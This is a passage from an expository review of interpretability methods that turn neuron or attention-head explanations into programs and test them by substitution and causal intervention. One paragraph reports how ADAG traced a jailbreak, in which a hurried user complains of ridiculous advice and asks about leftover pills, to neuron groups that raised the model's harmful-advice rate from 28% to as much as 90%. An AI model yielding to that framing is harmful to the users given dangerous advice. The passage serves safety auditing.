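Absence rules are common, though the paper's estimates range from more than a quarter of latents to a majority. Friedman and colleagues looked for a distractor that attracts more attention than the main earlier item and lowers the latent's activation. The distractor appears in 5% to 25% of passages that contain the skip-gram. Inserting a distracting word at the start of a passage lowered the activation, and each further copy lowered it more. Because the researchers find distractors in the weights rather than in a latent's strongest examples, their method is one of the few that can supply a reliable NOT condition.

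Outside the first layer, the items in these rules are latents rather than words, so each needs its own explanation before a person can apply the rule. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* avoids this by writing Python code for a whole attention head.

### Graphs with labels

A language model can also be summarised as a labelled graph instead of an executable program. The graph shows which groups of neurons influenced the answer to a particular prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the kind of analysis they had partly done by hand for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

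ADAG uses attribution to find the neurons that contributed to the model's top answers. For each neuron, it records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, so neurons with the same trigger but opposite effects go into different groups. A language model then writes candidate descriptions of what activates each group and, separately, of what the group promotes. A simulator predicts the recorded values from each description, and ADAG keeps the description of each kind whose predictions correlate best with those values.

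On groups that researchers had assembled by hand, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, within 0.01 of a human expert's. The automatic descriptions of what a group promotes scored 0.81, against 0.65 for the expert's. The descriptions also matched the effects of interventions. Without intervention, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off the group for the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer. Switching off most of the other groups individually had little effect.

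ADAG also found groups behind a jailbreak in which a hurried user complains of ridiculous advice and asks about leftover pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to "ridiculous" instead raised it to 90%, and switching that group off lowered it to 12%. An auditor would learn from this that the user's complaint affects how often the model gives harmful advice.

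A graph like this does not predict the answer to a new prompt, because the weights on the links between its groups hold only for the prompts they came from. It also has no threshold or rule that turns active groups into an answer. ADAG's simulator predicts how much each token contributed to a group, whereas a predicate requires predicting whether the group is active. But the graph shows intermediate steps, such as Dallas leading to Texas and Texas to Austin, that a single OR of ANDs over one layer leaves out.

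ADAG sampled 128 neurons from each layer and measured how much of each activation came from nearby words. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, a program or other simulator that is given only a short passage may lack the words that activated the neuron.

### Programs for a whole task

No published system seems to have combined neuron explanations written by a language model into a program for a whole task. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts complete programs, but from a Discrete Transformer, a purpose-built network, on small algorithmic tasks. With one layer, two attention heads and one feed-forward block, the method produced a valid program of 22 to 31 lines in every run on three tasks. It produced no valid programs without attention heads. *WASD* (2026) works on ordinary language models, but handles one prompt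 at a time. For each prompt, it looks for a set of neuron activations, joined by AND, that is sufficient for the model's output, meaning that fixing those neurons at those values reproduces the output often enough to reach a chosen precision.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a program for a whole task. They fine-tuned small language models, mainly Qwen3.5-0.8B, on tasks such as spotting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm. J-Miner builds its variables from words rather than neurons. It takes the model's internal state at each token in the later layers and translates it into the vocabulary words it points towards most strongly. The variable "worse", for example, is true for a message if "worse" is among those words at any token in the message. Words that name the task or its classes are excluded.

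J-Miner ranks the variables by how much more often they are true for one predicted class than for the other, which is the purity score minus 1. It then fits either a formula of at most five conditions or a weighted sum to the classifier's own answers. On six tasks with two classes, rules with one variable agreed with the classifier on 76.7% of new messages on average, rules with two on 81.1% and rules with 16 on 88.8%. A rule that always gave the more common answer would agree on 50% to 57%. For spam, one variable was enough for 90% agreement on the data used to build the rule.

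Rules over the literal words of a message did much worse than rules over J-Miner variables. On the five tasks where the comparison was possible, a rule with one J-Miner variable had 80.4% fidelity, while a rule with 32 words had 74.6%. The J-Miner rules also reproduced some of the classifier's mistakes. On 281 messages that the classifier got wrong, the 16-variable rules gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, against 50.9% for the word rules, which is about the rate expected from guessing between two classes.

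The rule can run without the classifier if another model supplies the variables. Gao and colleagues left the rule unchanged and trained a text reader with 33 million parameters to predict from the message which variables are true. Fidelity rose to 91.1%, from 88.8% with the real variables. When they also trained the reader to match the classifier's final answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the reader did not predict the variables more accurately. Its errors tended to push the rule's score towards the classifier's answer. The reader had in effect learned to encode that answer in the variables, so the higher fidelity is only weak evidence that the variables explain the decision.

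A person doing the reader's job would not get much help from the names. In one negative review, "worse" and "amazing" were both true although neither word appeared in the text. "NOT worse" means only that the method did not observe the word, so the review may still be harsh.

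## Running the network on its explanations

J-Miner's text reader passed its predictions to a short rule. A researcher can instead pass the predictions from neuron explanations back into the network and let the remaining layers produce the answer. This method, called substitution, tests the explanations without a rule from the program's author, because the network combines the predictions itself.

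To test the explanation of n1, the refund neuron in the shop's small filter, a researcher runs the filter on a message and records its score. A simulator predicts n1's activation from the explanation "mentions a refund". The researcher then replaces n1's real activation with this prediction, leaves n2 and n3 unchanged, runs the filter again, and compares the two scores. For "Please reimburse me for the lamp", the simulator wrongly predicts that n1 is on, which raises the score from −1 to 1. The same mistake about n4, the high-rating neuron, would not change the score because n4's weight is 0. Substitution therefore measures errors only by their effect on the output.

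### Scoring one neuron

A small change in the output can mean that the prediction was good or that the neuron hardly matters. Ablation scoring separates these cases by comparing the prediction with a crude replacement, the neuron's average activation on every input:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

A perfect prediction scores 1, one no better than always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose n1's activations vary by degree and average 0.25 over four messages. The filter multiplies n1 by 2, so an error of 0.2 in n1's predicted activation changes the filter's score by 0.4.

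| Message | Real n1 | Predicted n1 | Change with prediction | Change with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want a refund" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| "Is this lamp refundable?" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Please reimburse me for the lamp" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "When do you open?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The changes add up to 1.2 with the predictions and 2.6 with the average, so the explanation scores 1 − 1.2/2.6 = 0.54.

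OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 defined this score for language models. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the score measures the change in the model's output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the tokens of a text. OpenAI considered ablation scoring the better test, but it took a lot of compute, so the project mostly reported correlations.

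Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, point out that most of OpenAI's explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on randomly chosen text. They attribute this partly to explanations that cover only a neuron's strongest activations. They switched off each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An explanation that fits only the top 100 images therefore covers very little of the channel's effect on the output.

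"Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons" describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Its explanation starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The method first estimates how likely each concept is to be present in each image, using either human labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. It then fits the weights so that the sum of these probabilities predicts the neuron's activation, adding concepts until another one barely improves the prediction or there are ten. Because the explanation predicts a number for each image, there is no need to choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as active.

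For the test, a different SigLIP model estimates the probabilities on new images, because using the same model to write and simulate the explanations could hide a mistake that both steps share. Two constants, fitted on separate images, put the predictions on the neuron's scale. For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the explanations with SigLIP concepts had an average ablation score of 0.073 and those with human labels 0.043, while the best of three earlier methods scored 0.022. Even the best explanations avoided only about 7% of the change caused by substituting the average activation.

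The low scores are less surprising given the correlations, which averaged 0.377 for the best method. After rescaling, predictions with a correlation of r have a typical error √(1 − r²) times as large as the error from always predicting the average. If the output changes in proportion to the error, the ablation score is 1 − √(1 − r²). For r = 0.377 this gives 0.074, almost exactly the measured value. Oikarinen and Weng also observed a quadratic relationship between the two scores, which this formula approximates when r is small. By the same formula, even a correlation of 0.8 would give an ablation score of only 0.4, leaving most of the neuron's effect unexplained.

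A program can do better than you would expect from these scores, because its predicates only have to put the activation on the correct side of a threshold, while a substituted activation has to be about the right size.

### Rewriting a layer in sentences

Replacing one neuron leaves all the others with their real activations. Paulo and Belrose instead replaced a whole layer's worth of units at once, in the feed-forward part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They did this in five steps.

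First, they replaced the layer with a transcoder that had 32,768 latents and kept only the 32 strongest on each token. The transcoder also had a skip connection, a linear path from input to output that bypasses the latents. This path presumably kept running during the test, so part of the "rewritten" layer did not depend on any explanation.

Second, a language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent from texts in which it was active.

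Third, Llama 3 8B, acting as the simulator, read each explanation alongside a text and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the latent should be active on the text's last token. The researchers averaged the ratings, weighting each by the probability the simulator gave it.

Fourth, they converted the ratings into activations by quantile normalisation, which matches the distribution of the predictions to that of the real activations. Suppose a latent is active on two of ten tokens, with activations 5 and 2, and the simulator rates the ten tokens 7, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Using these ratings directly would make the latent at least slightly active on every token. Normalisation instead gives the token rated 7 an activation of 5, the token rated 6 an activation of 2, and the other eight an activation of 0.

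Normalisation corrects how often the latent is active but keeps the simulator's ranking of the tokens. If the latent is truly active only on the tokens rated 7 and 4, the predicted activations are right for the first, miss the second, and wrongly show the latent as active on the token rated 6.

Fifth, they kept the 32 highest predictions on each token, used the transcoder to turn them into an output, and ran the rest of the model. They compared the resulting next-token loss with the unmodified model's average of 3.19.

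The increase in loss was statistically similar to the increase from replacing the transcoder's output with zeros, and part of it came from the transcoder itself.

Paulo and Belrose also rewrote only a fraction of the latents and kept the real activations of the rest. If a few latents had good explanations, rewriting just those should have harmed the model's predictions much less than setting them to zero. But when they started with the latents whose explanations had the best detection scores, zeroing was only slightly worse than rewriting for every fraction they tried. When they chose the latents at random, rewriting was worse than zeroing. The results were similar with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's main stream of activations.

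The calibration needed more data than was practical to collect. It compared the real activations on 10 million tokens with predictions on only 10,000. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000 is active about ten times in 10,000 tokens, so very few values determine its cut-off. With predictions on only 1,000 tokens, it would be active about once, and the loss was much worse.

The rewritten model did beat zeroing when Paulo and Belrose normalised the predictions to the real activations on the test texts themselves. This gave each latent the right overall frequency on those texts, information that would not be available to a simulator for new text. They expect that 100,000 texts would have closed most of the gap.

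### False activations

The simulator's main weakness was its low specificity, meaning that it predicted activity for too many inactive latents. On each token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. With a specificity of 99%, the simulator would wrongly mark about 327 latents as active, ten times the number that really are. Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%, which would give about 6,500 false activations. Even if the simulator never missed an active latent, only about one in 200 of its positive predictions would then be right. Specificity would have to be about 99.9% for false activations not to outnumber real ones.

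Normalisation removes most of the false activations, but it also sets many correctly predicted activations to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the explanations are not specific enough without normalisation, and that the simulator is not sensitive enough with it. They suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that it has to describe how they differ.

EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, had earlier tried to separate these errors in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents, about 50 of them active on each token. When the simulator counted a latent as active at 50% confidence or more, it predicted about 9,000 active latents and found 40% of the real ones, so roughly 20 of the 9,000 were correct. The simulator's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, since raising the cut-off to 99.9% still left about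 170 predicted latents, which included a real one only 1% of the time.

The researchers then made the task easier. They asked the simulator only about latents that really were active, and when it recognised one, they gave that latent its real activation. The simulator identified 34% of the active latents when the explanations were based on each latent's strongest examples, and 42% when they were based on examples across its whole range. Using a simulator with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion raised this only to 44%, but telling the smaller one how well each explanation had scored in earlier tests raised it to 58%. The model could often still write coherent text, because the strongest latents were the easiest to recognise. The size of an activation was harder to predict than its presence. Even for latents already known to be active, the correlations between predicted and real sizes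 were between 0.16 and 0.21.

A program that uses only 20 of Pythia's latents would still get far more false activations than real ones. If each latent is active on one token in 1,000, an average of 0.02 of the 20 are active on a given token, but a simulator with 80% specificity would wrongly mark about four as active. This ratio is the same as for the whole layer, because it depends on how rarely each latent is active, not on how many there are. An author who wants to run a program from explanations alone would therefore do better with units that are active fairly often, or with questions about a whole message instead of a single token.

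### Rewriting attention heads in Python

Atkinson and Feucht cite a suggestion from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that explanations might be better written in a programming language, because the meaning of code is exact. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* does this for attention heads, explaining each with a Python function that takes a text and returns a grid of predicted attention weights, with a row for each token.

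For each function, the researchers recorded a head's weights on simple children's stories and listed the strongest 2.5% of them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a candidate function, which could use standard tools for parsing sentences. The researchers ran the function on other stories, showed the language model where it had matched the head's weights best and worst, and asked for one revision. The 1,664 functions, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

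They scored a function by an IoU for weights, which compares the head's weight with the function's for each pair of tokens. It is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the function gives all its weight to the first. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the IoU is about 0.54.

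The researchers tried every function in the library on every head and kept the best match. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best match was not the function written for that head.

| Model | Attention heads | Mean IoU, head's own function | Mean IoU, best function (appendix) | Mean IoU, best function (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
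| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3B | 672 | – | – | 0.79 |

The paper gives two different figures for the best functions without reconciling them. BERT, the fourth model, reads text in both directions, and most of its heads had low scores. The paper suggests that heads in larger models are easier to describe because each does a narrower job. However, GPT-2 has far fewer heads than the other two models, so if each model's library holds only its own functions, there were also fewer functions to choose from for GPT-2. The appendix also describes the matches for Llama 3B as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, although Llama 3B has the highest average in the table.

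A function can match a head by chance or miss what matters about it, so the researchers put the functions' weights into the running models. They replaced the heads in order of IoU, starting with the best match, and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the stories rose by as little as 16% on average, an increase in loss of about 0.15.

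The researchers made two comparisons, using the same order of replacement. First, they gave each head a random function from a different category, for example a grammatical function in place of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. The categories failed the paper's own test of whether their attention patterns are distinct, so the wrong functions were not cleanly different from the right ones. Second, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. This did less damage than the wrong functions, which add information from the wrong tokens.

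### Why the first heads say little

Comparison with deletion, which sets heads to zero, is the harder test for the functions. In GPT-2 and Llama 3B, the functions raised perplexity less than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted.

The order of replacement explains much of this. The paper attributes the TinyLlama result to attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their weight on one token, often the first, and contribute almost nothing to the output. A function that always attends to the first token matches such a head very well, so these heads are among the first replaced. Deleting them would also barely raise perplexity. Perplexity after the first replacements would therefore be about as low even if the functions had no connection to what the model computes.

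The same problem affects the question-answering tests. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers report no significant loss of accuracy with up to 30% to 40% of heads replaced, and conclude that the functions capture almost all of what those heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly identical accuracy until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each test had only 200 questions, so the margin of error is up to seven percentage points. The conclusion is too strong for the heads replaced first. The later replacements are better evidence, because there the functions did clearly better than deletion.

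Applying ablation scoring to each head, with deletion as the baseline, would correct for this. If deleting a head raises perplexity by 0.5% and replacing it with its function raises perplexity by 0.4%, the function scores only 0.2, even though the replacement barely affects the model. If deletion raises perplexity by 20% and replacement by 4%, the function scores 0.8. Averaging these scores over the heads that matter most would be more informative than a curve that begins with the easiest heads.

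The paper acknowledges that many heads still have an IoU below 0.6 and that many of the best-matching functions are simple. It also warns that the small improvements in question answering after the first replacements may come from removing useless heads.

### Putting a whole activation vector into words

A newer method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes the whole activation vector, the list of thousands of numbers that a layer holds for one token, rather than one unit at a time. The natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives the vector in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and tries to rebuild the vector.

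The two models train together to make the rebuilt vector match the original. This goal doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, compared with 30% to 40% after the initial training on summaries. Rewording the verbalizer's text or translating it into French lowered this share only slightly, which suggests that the phrasing doesn't contain a hidden code.

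The researchers also edited the verbalizer's text and passed the result back into the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text for the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt vectors from both the original and the edited text, and added the difference to the model's real vector. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the time and sometimes in garbled lines.

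Strict substitution, which replaces the real vector with the rebuilt one, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. The words can thus influence the output, but whether they can replace the vector depends on the model and the layer.

Many of the specific statements in the verbalizer's text are false. It may mention a king when the passage is only about his dynasty, or quote sentences that do not appear in the passage. Deleting true statements worsened the rebuilt vector more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The researchers therefore read the texts for themes and put more trust in claims that recur across several tokens.

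Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal. A text can contain enough information to pick out the right vector and still be wrong about what the vector does, much as a library shelf mark can lead to a book without describing its contents. Successfully rebuilding a vector from a text is therefore little evidence that the text describes the vector's function correctly. The editing experiments partly answer this objection, because the edited words had the effects their meaning suggests. In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a text about even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this result shows a causal connection but leaves open whether the vector holds a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain answer.

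More training does not reliably make the texts more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained such autoencoders on Qwen3 8B and tested them on several tasks. The texts often held information that the model could not state itself. For example, Qwen3 judged an essay writer's native language more accurately from the texts than from the essay. All scores improved in the first 100 rounds of joint training. After that, the texts became worse at showing the date of a book and the method behind a maths answer, even though the rebuilt vectors kept improving. Rewarding true statements throughout training made the texts vague, so they rewarded them only for 50 rounds at the end, which reduced false claims.

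One of their tests is close to a program's purpose of predicting what the network does. Qwen3 saw 30 questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the text whether its answer would have changed without the mark. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements helped with this. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that a vector may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different input. They also cite a finding that such methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

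The explanation of n1 is written once and applies to every message, so a person can use it to predict what the filter will do with a message nobody has sent yet. Losing this ability is the main disadvantage of a verbalizer compared with a program built from neuron explanations. A verbalizer writes a new text for each token, and only after the network has computed the vector. It supplies no thresholds and no rule, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it gives no insight into the algorithms a model uses. It also takes a lot of computation, since it generates about 500 tokens of text for each vector. Its advantage is that it can describe anything in the vector, including combinations that no single neuron represents, without anyone choosing units first.

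In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tried to describe computation instead of a state. The natural-language transcoder receives the difference between the vector that enters a stack of layers and the vector that leaves it, describes that difference in words, and rebuilds it from the description. Hao used all 24 layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B, so the text had to convey everything the model added between reading a token and predicting the next one.

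The rebuilt differences accounted for 50% of the variation on 5,000 new examples, up from 12% before the two parts trained together. Using the rebuilt difference left the model's most likely next token unchanged only 29.5% of the time. Hao also read 100 of the explanations. The described continuation was plausible in 48 of them, and the statements about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely were correct in 48, but only 20 met both conditions. The method did best when few continuations were possible and worst with names, dates and parts of words. For example, it often predicted that a date was coming but not which one. This is an early experiment on a very small model, and Hao expects a larger one to do better.

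### Comparing the results

The Python functions did better than the sentences, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| Source | What the explanations replaced | Network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and Weng | One neuron at a time | ResNet-50 | Change in loss, compared with the average activation | 7% of the change avoided |
| Paulo and Belrose | All 32,768 latents of one layer | Pythia 160M | Loss on general text | About as bad as zeros |
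| *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* | Weights of the best-matched quarter of heads | GPT-2 small, TinyLlama, Llama 3B | Perplexity on children's stories | Up by 16% at best |
| Hao | The combined effect of all 24 layers | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Same most likely next token | 29.5% agreement |

The Python functions had the easiest conditions. The researchers could leave the worst-matched heads untouched, whereas Paulo and Belrose ended by replacing every latent in the layer. The functions also replaced only the attention weights, so each head still collected the network's own information from each token. A simulated latent keeps none of that information, and a wrong one adds a fixed direction to the layer's output that should not be there. The researchers also wrote and tested the functions on the same kind of simple story.

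Some of the advantage probably comes from the code itself. A function returns the same numbers every time, and it avoids the errors a simulator makes when it misinterprets an explanation or produces ratings that are too high. The weights for each token must also add up to 1, so a function that gives one token too much weight must give others less. No similar constraint keeps a simulator from activating 6,500 latents at once. In OthelloGPT, the model of the board game, decision trees could also replace the well-described neurons with little loss of performance. The trees' conditions were also exact, and referred to board squares whose state the researchers knew for certain.

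Other evidence suggests that the choice of component matters more than the language of the explanation. Many attention heads attend to simple positions, such as the first token, and a handful of functions covers most of them. The functions that Claude wrote for particular TinyLlama heads averaged an IoU of only 0.28, so writing code was not enough to describe a head accurately. Searching a large library for the best match to each head more than doubled that figure. A similar search might help with neurons, since an explanation written for one neuron may fit another neuron better than that neuron's own explanation does.

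An experiment could separate these causes by using one model and one kind of text, with both a sentence and a function written for every attention head and feed-forward latent. It would replace these units in order of how much deleting each one worsens the model's performance, starting with the most important, and report the share of that decline that each kind of explanation avoids.

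## Testing whether the program computes what the network computes

Unlike substitution, fidelity tests the program's rule, but only on the on/off patterns that occur in the data. Suppose every angry customer of the shop asks for a refund, and no other customer does. Neurons n1 (refund) and n2 (anger) are then always on together, and "n1 AND NOT n3" matches the filter's output on every message. It therefore has the same fidelity as the correct program, "(n1 OR n2) AND NOT n3", and is shorter.

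A researcher can tell the two programs apart by running the filter on an angry refund request and setting n1 to 0. Since n2 is still on, the score only drops from 3 to 1 and the filter still flags the message, but the shorter program doesn't flag it. The shorter program will make the same mistake without any intervention when an angry customer writes about a broken lamp and doesn't ask for money.

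In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. On the shop's data, the shorter program is only behaviourally faithful.

### Changing one neuron

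In the simplest causal test, the researcher sets one activation in the network by hand, sets the matching predicate in the program to the same value, and checks whether the two outputs still agree.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a network can represent information without using it. The filter's n4 (high rating) is an example. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from explaining what it does. Switching on n3 (thanks) stops the filter from flagging a plain refund request, so n3 matters. But n3 might override every complaint, or it might outweigh only a single sign of one. These explanations differ on a message with n1, n2 and n3 all on. The score there is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, so n3 overrides n1 and n2 together.

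The result of an intervention can depend on the value the researcher gives the neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. He picked 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to new ones. But when he replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed.

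The 12 neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, typically differing from their averages by 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on them being on, but they carried no detectable information about the particular question. Zeroing them makes them look important, even though as predicates they would always be true and add nothing to a program. Replacing a neuron's activation with one from another real input is therefore safer than replacing it with zero.

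Even a well-chosen intervention measures both the direct effect of the change and the rest of the network's response to it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed attention heads from a language model and later parts of the model partly compensated, by an amount that varied between inputs.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention extends activation patching to the program. The researcher runs the network on a base input, such as an angry refund request, but sets one neuron to the activation it has on a source input, such as a thank-you note. She then runs the program on the base input with the matching predicate set to its value on the source input, and compares the program's output with the network's.

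| Neuron swapped | n1, n2, n3 after the swap | Filter's score | Filter flags? | "n1 AND NOT n3" | "(n1 OR n2) AND NOT n3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| n2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| n3 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | no | no | no |

This test is based on causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for research on the internal workings of networks. A researcher first needs a way to translate the network's internal state into the program's variables. For a program built from neurons, this means applying the thresholds. Under the condition described in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), intervening on the network and then translating must give the same state as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the program.

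Under a strict reading, a program either meets this condition or fails it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this makes partly correct explanations hard to assess. Researchers therefore usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

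A wrong program can still score high. Only four on/off patterns occur in the shop's data: no neuron on, n3 alone, n1 with n2, and all three. With four possible bases, four possible sources and three neurons to swap, there are 48 swaps. The wrong program agrees with the filter on 44 of them, or 92%, because most swaps change neither the program's verdict nor the filter's. On the ten swaps that change at least one of these verdicts, it agrees on only six. It is useful to report the score on such swaps separately, just as it is useful to report fidelity for each class when most answers are "no".

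Scores can also differ between the steps of one explanation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests a published account of how GPT-2 identifies who receives an object. In this account, one set of attention heads suppresses the giver's name, and another set then copies the remaining name into the answer. Swapping the outputs of the copying heads gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the suppressing heads. Swaps on random connections gave it about 1% of the time, so the account of the earlier step is far better than chance but clearly incomplete. Additional training that concentrated the behaviour in fewer connections raised the 64.5% to 93.0%, but that result describes the retrained model, and an auditor has to explain the original.

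### GPT-4's explanations under both kinds of test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied these ideas to explanations GPT-4 wrote in OpenAI's 2023 project. The researchers sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation.

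The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. GPT-4's own scores did not predict these errors, since their correlation with the results was −0.1.

The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's mixture of high-activation and random passages. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "2000 and 2001". Passages containing "2001" are so rare that a sample of ten would probably include none, so the explanation could get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

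The intervention test checked whether a neuron represents the concept its explanation names. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built two tasks for each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of all explanations. They then swapped the activations of progressively larger sets of neurons, starting with those whose explanations scored highest.

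On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons explained as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons the researchers had picked because their activations correlated with the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the behaviour in the expected way on any task.

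This test is stricter than a program requires. In the filter, giving n1 the activation it has on a thank-you note does not stop an angry refund request from being flagged, so n1 would fail the test even though "mentions a refund" is a correct explanation. The program "(n1 OR n2) AND NOT n3" predicts this result, so a test of the program would count it as agreement. The strictness of the test does less to explain the comparison between ways of choosing neurons, because the neurons picked by correlation faced the same test.

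The researchers concluded that English is poorly suited to explaining neurons. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the words "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. People resolve these ambiguities by asking each other what they meant. A restricted form of English would avoid some of them, but readers would have to learn it, so the researchers preferred an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

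Later work followed this advice with the Python functions for attention heads and the decision trees for OthelloGPT's neurons. It also qualified the finding about single neurons. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. He tested each of three small language models on the 10 or 11 questions it could reliably answer. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model is asked only the first step ("which country is the Eiffel Tower in?"). This made the model rank the intermediate answer, "France", above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Random sets of 12 neurons never did. In 8 of the 28 cases, a single neuron was enough.

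The two results are compatible. The audit of GPT-2 XL looked for neurons that carry a concept across many inputs, while Yavuz picked neurons for their effect on one question. Those neurons had much weaker effects on other questions. Part of their effect was simply disruption, since activations from a different two-step question also substantially lowered the preference for the right answer.

### Checking every stage of the program

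Swaps show whether the program and the network respond alike to a change. A program with several steps also has to match the network at each step, and errors in early steps can build up. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, turned this requirement into four axioms. Each must hold for nearly all inputs, up to an error rate that the researcher measures:

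1. Prefix equivalence: after each step, the program's state matches the network's translated state when the program has run from the input.
2. Component equivalence: each step gives the matching state when it starts from the network's own translated state.
3. Prefix replaceability: the network gives the same answer when the program supplies everything up to a given layer.
4. Component replaceability: the network gives the same answer when the program replaces only one layer.

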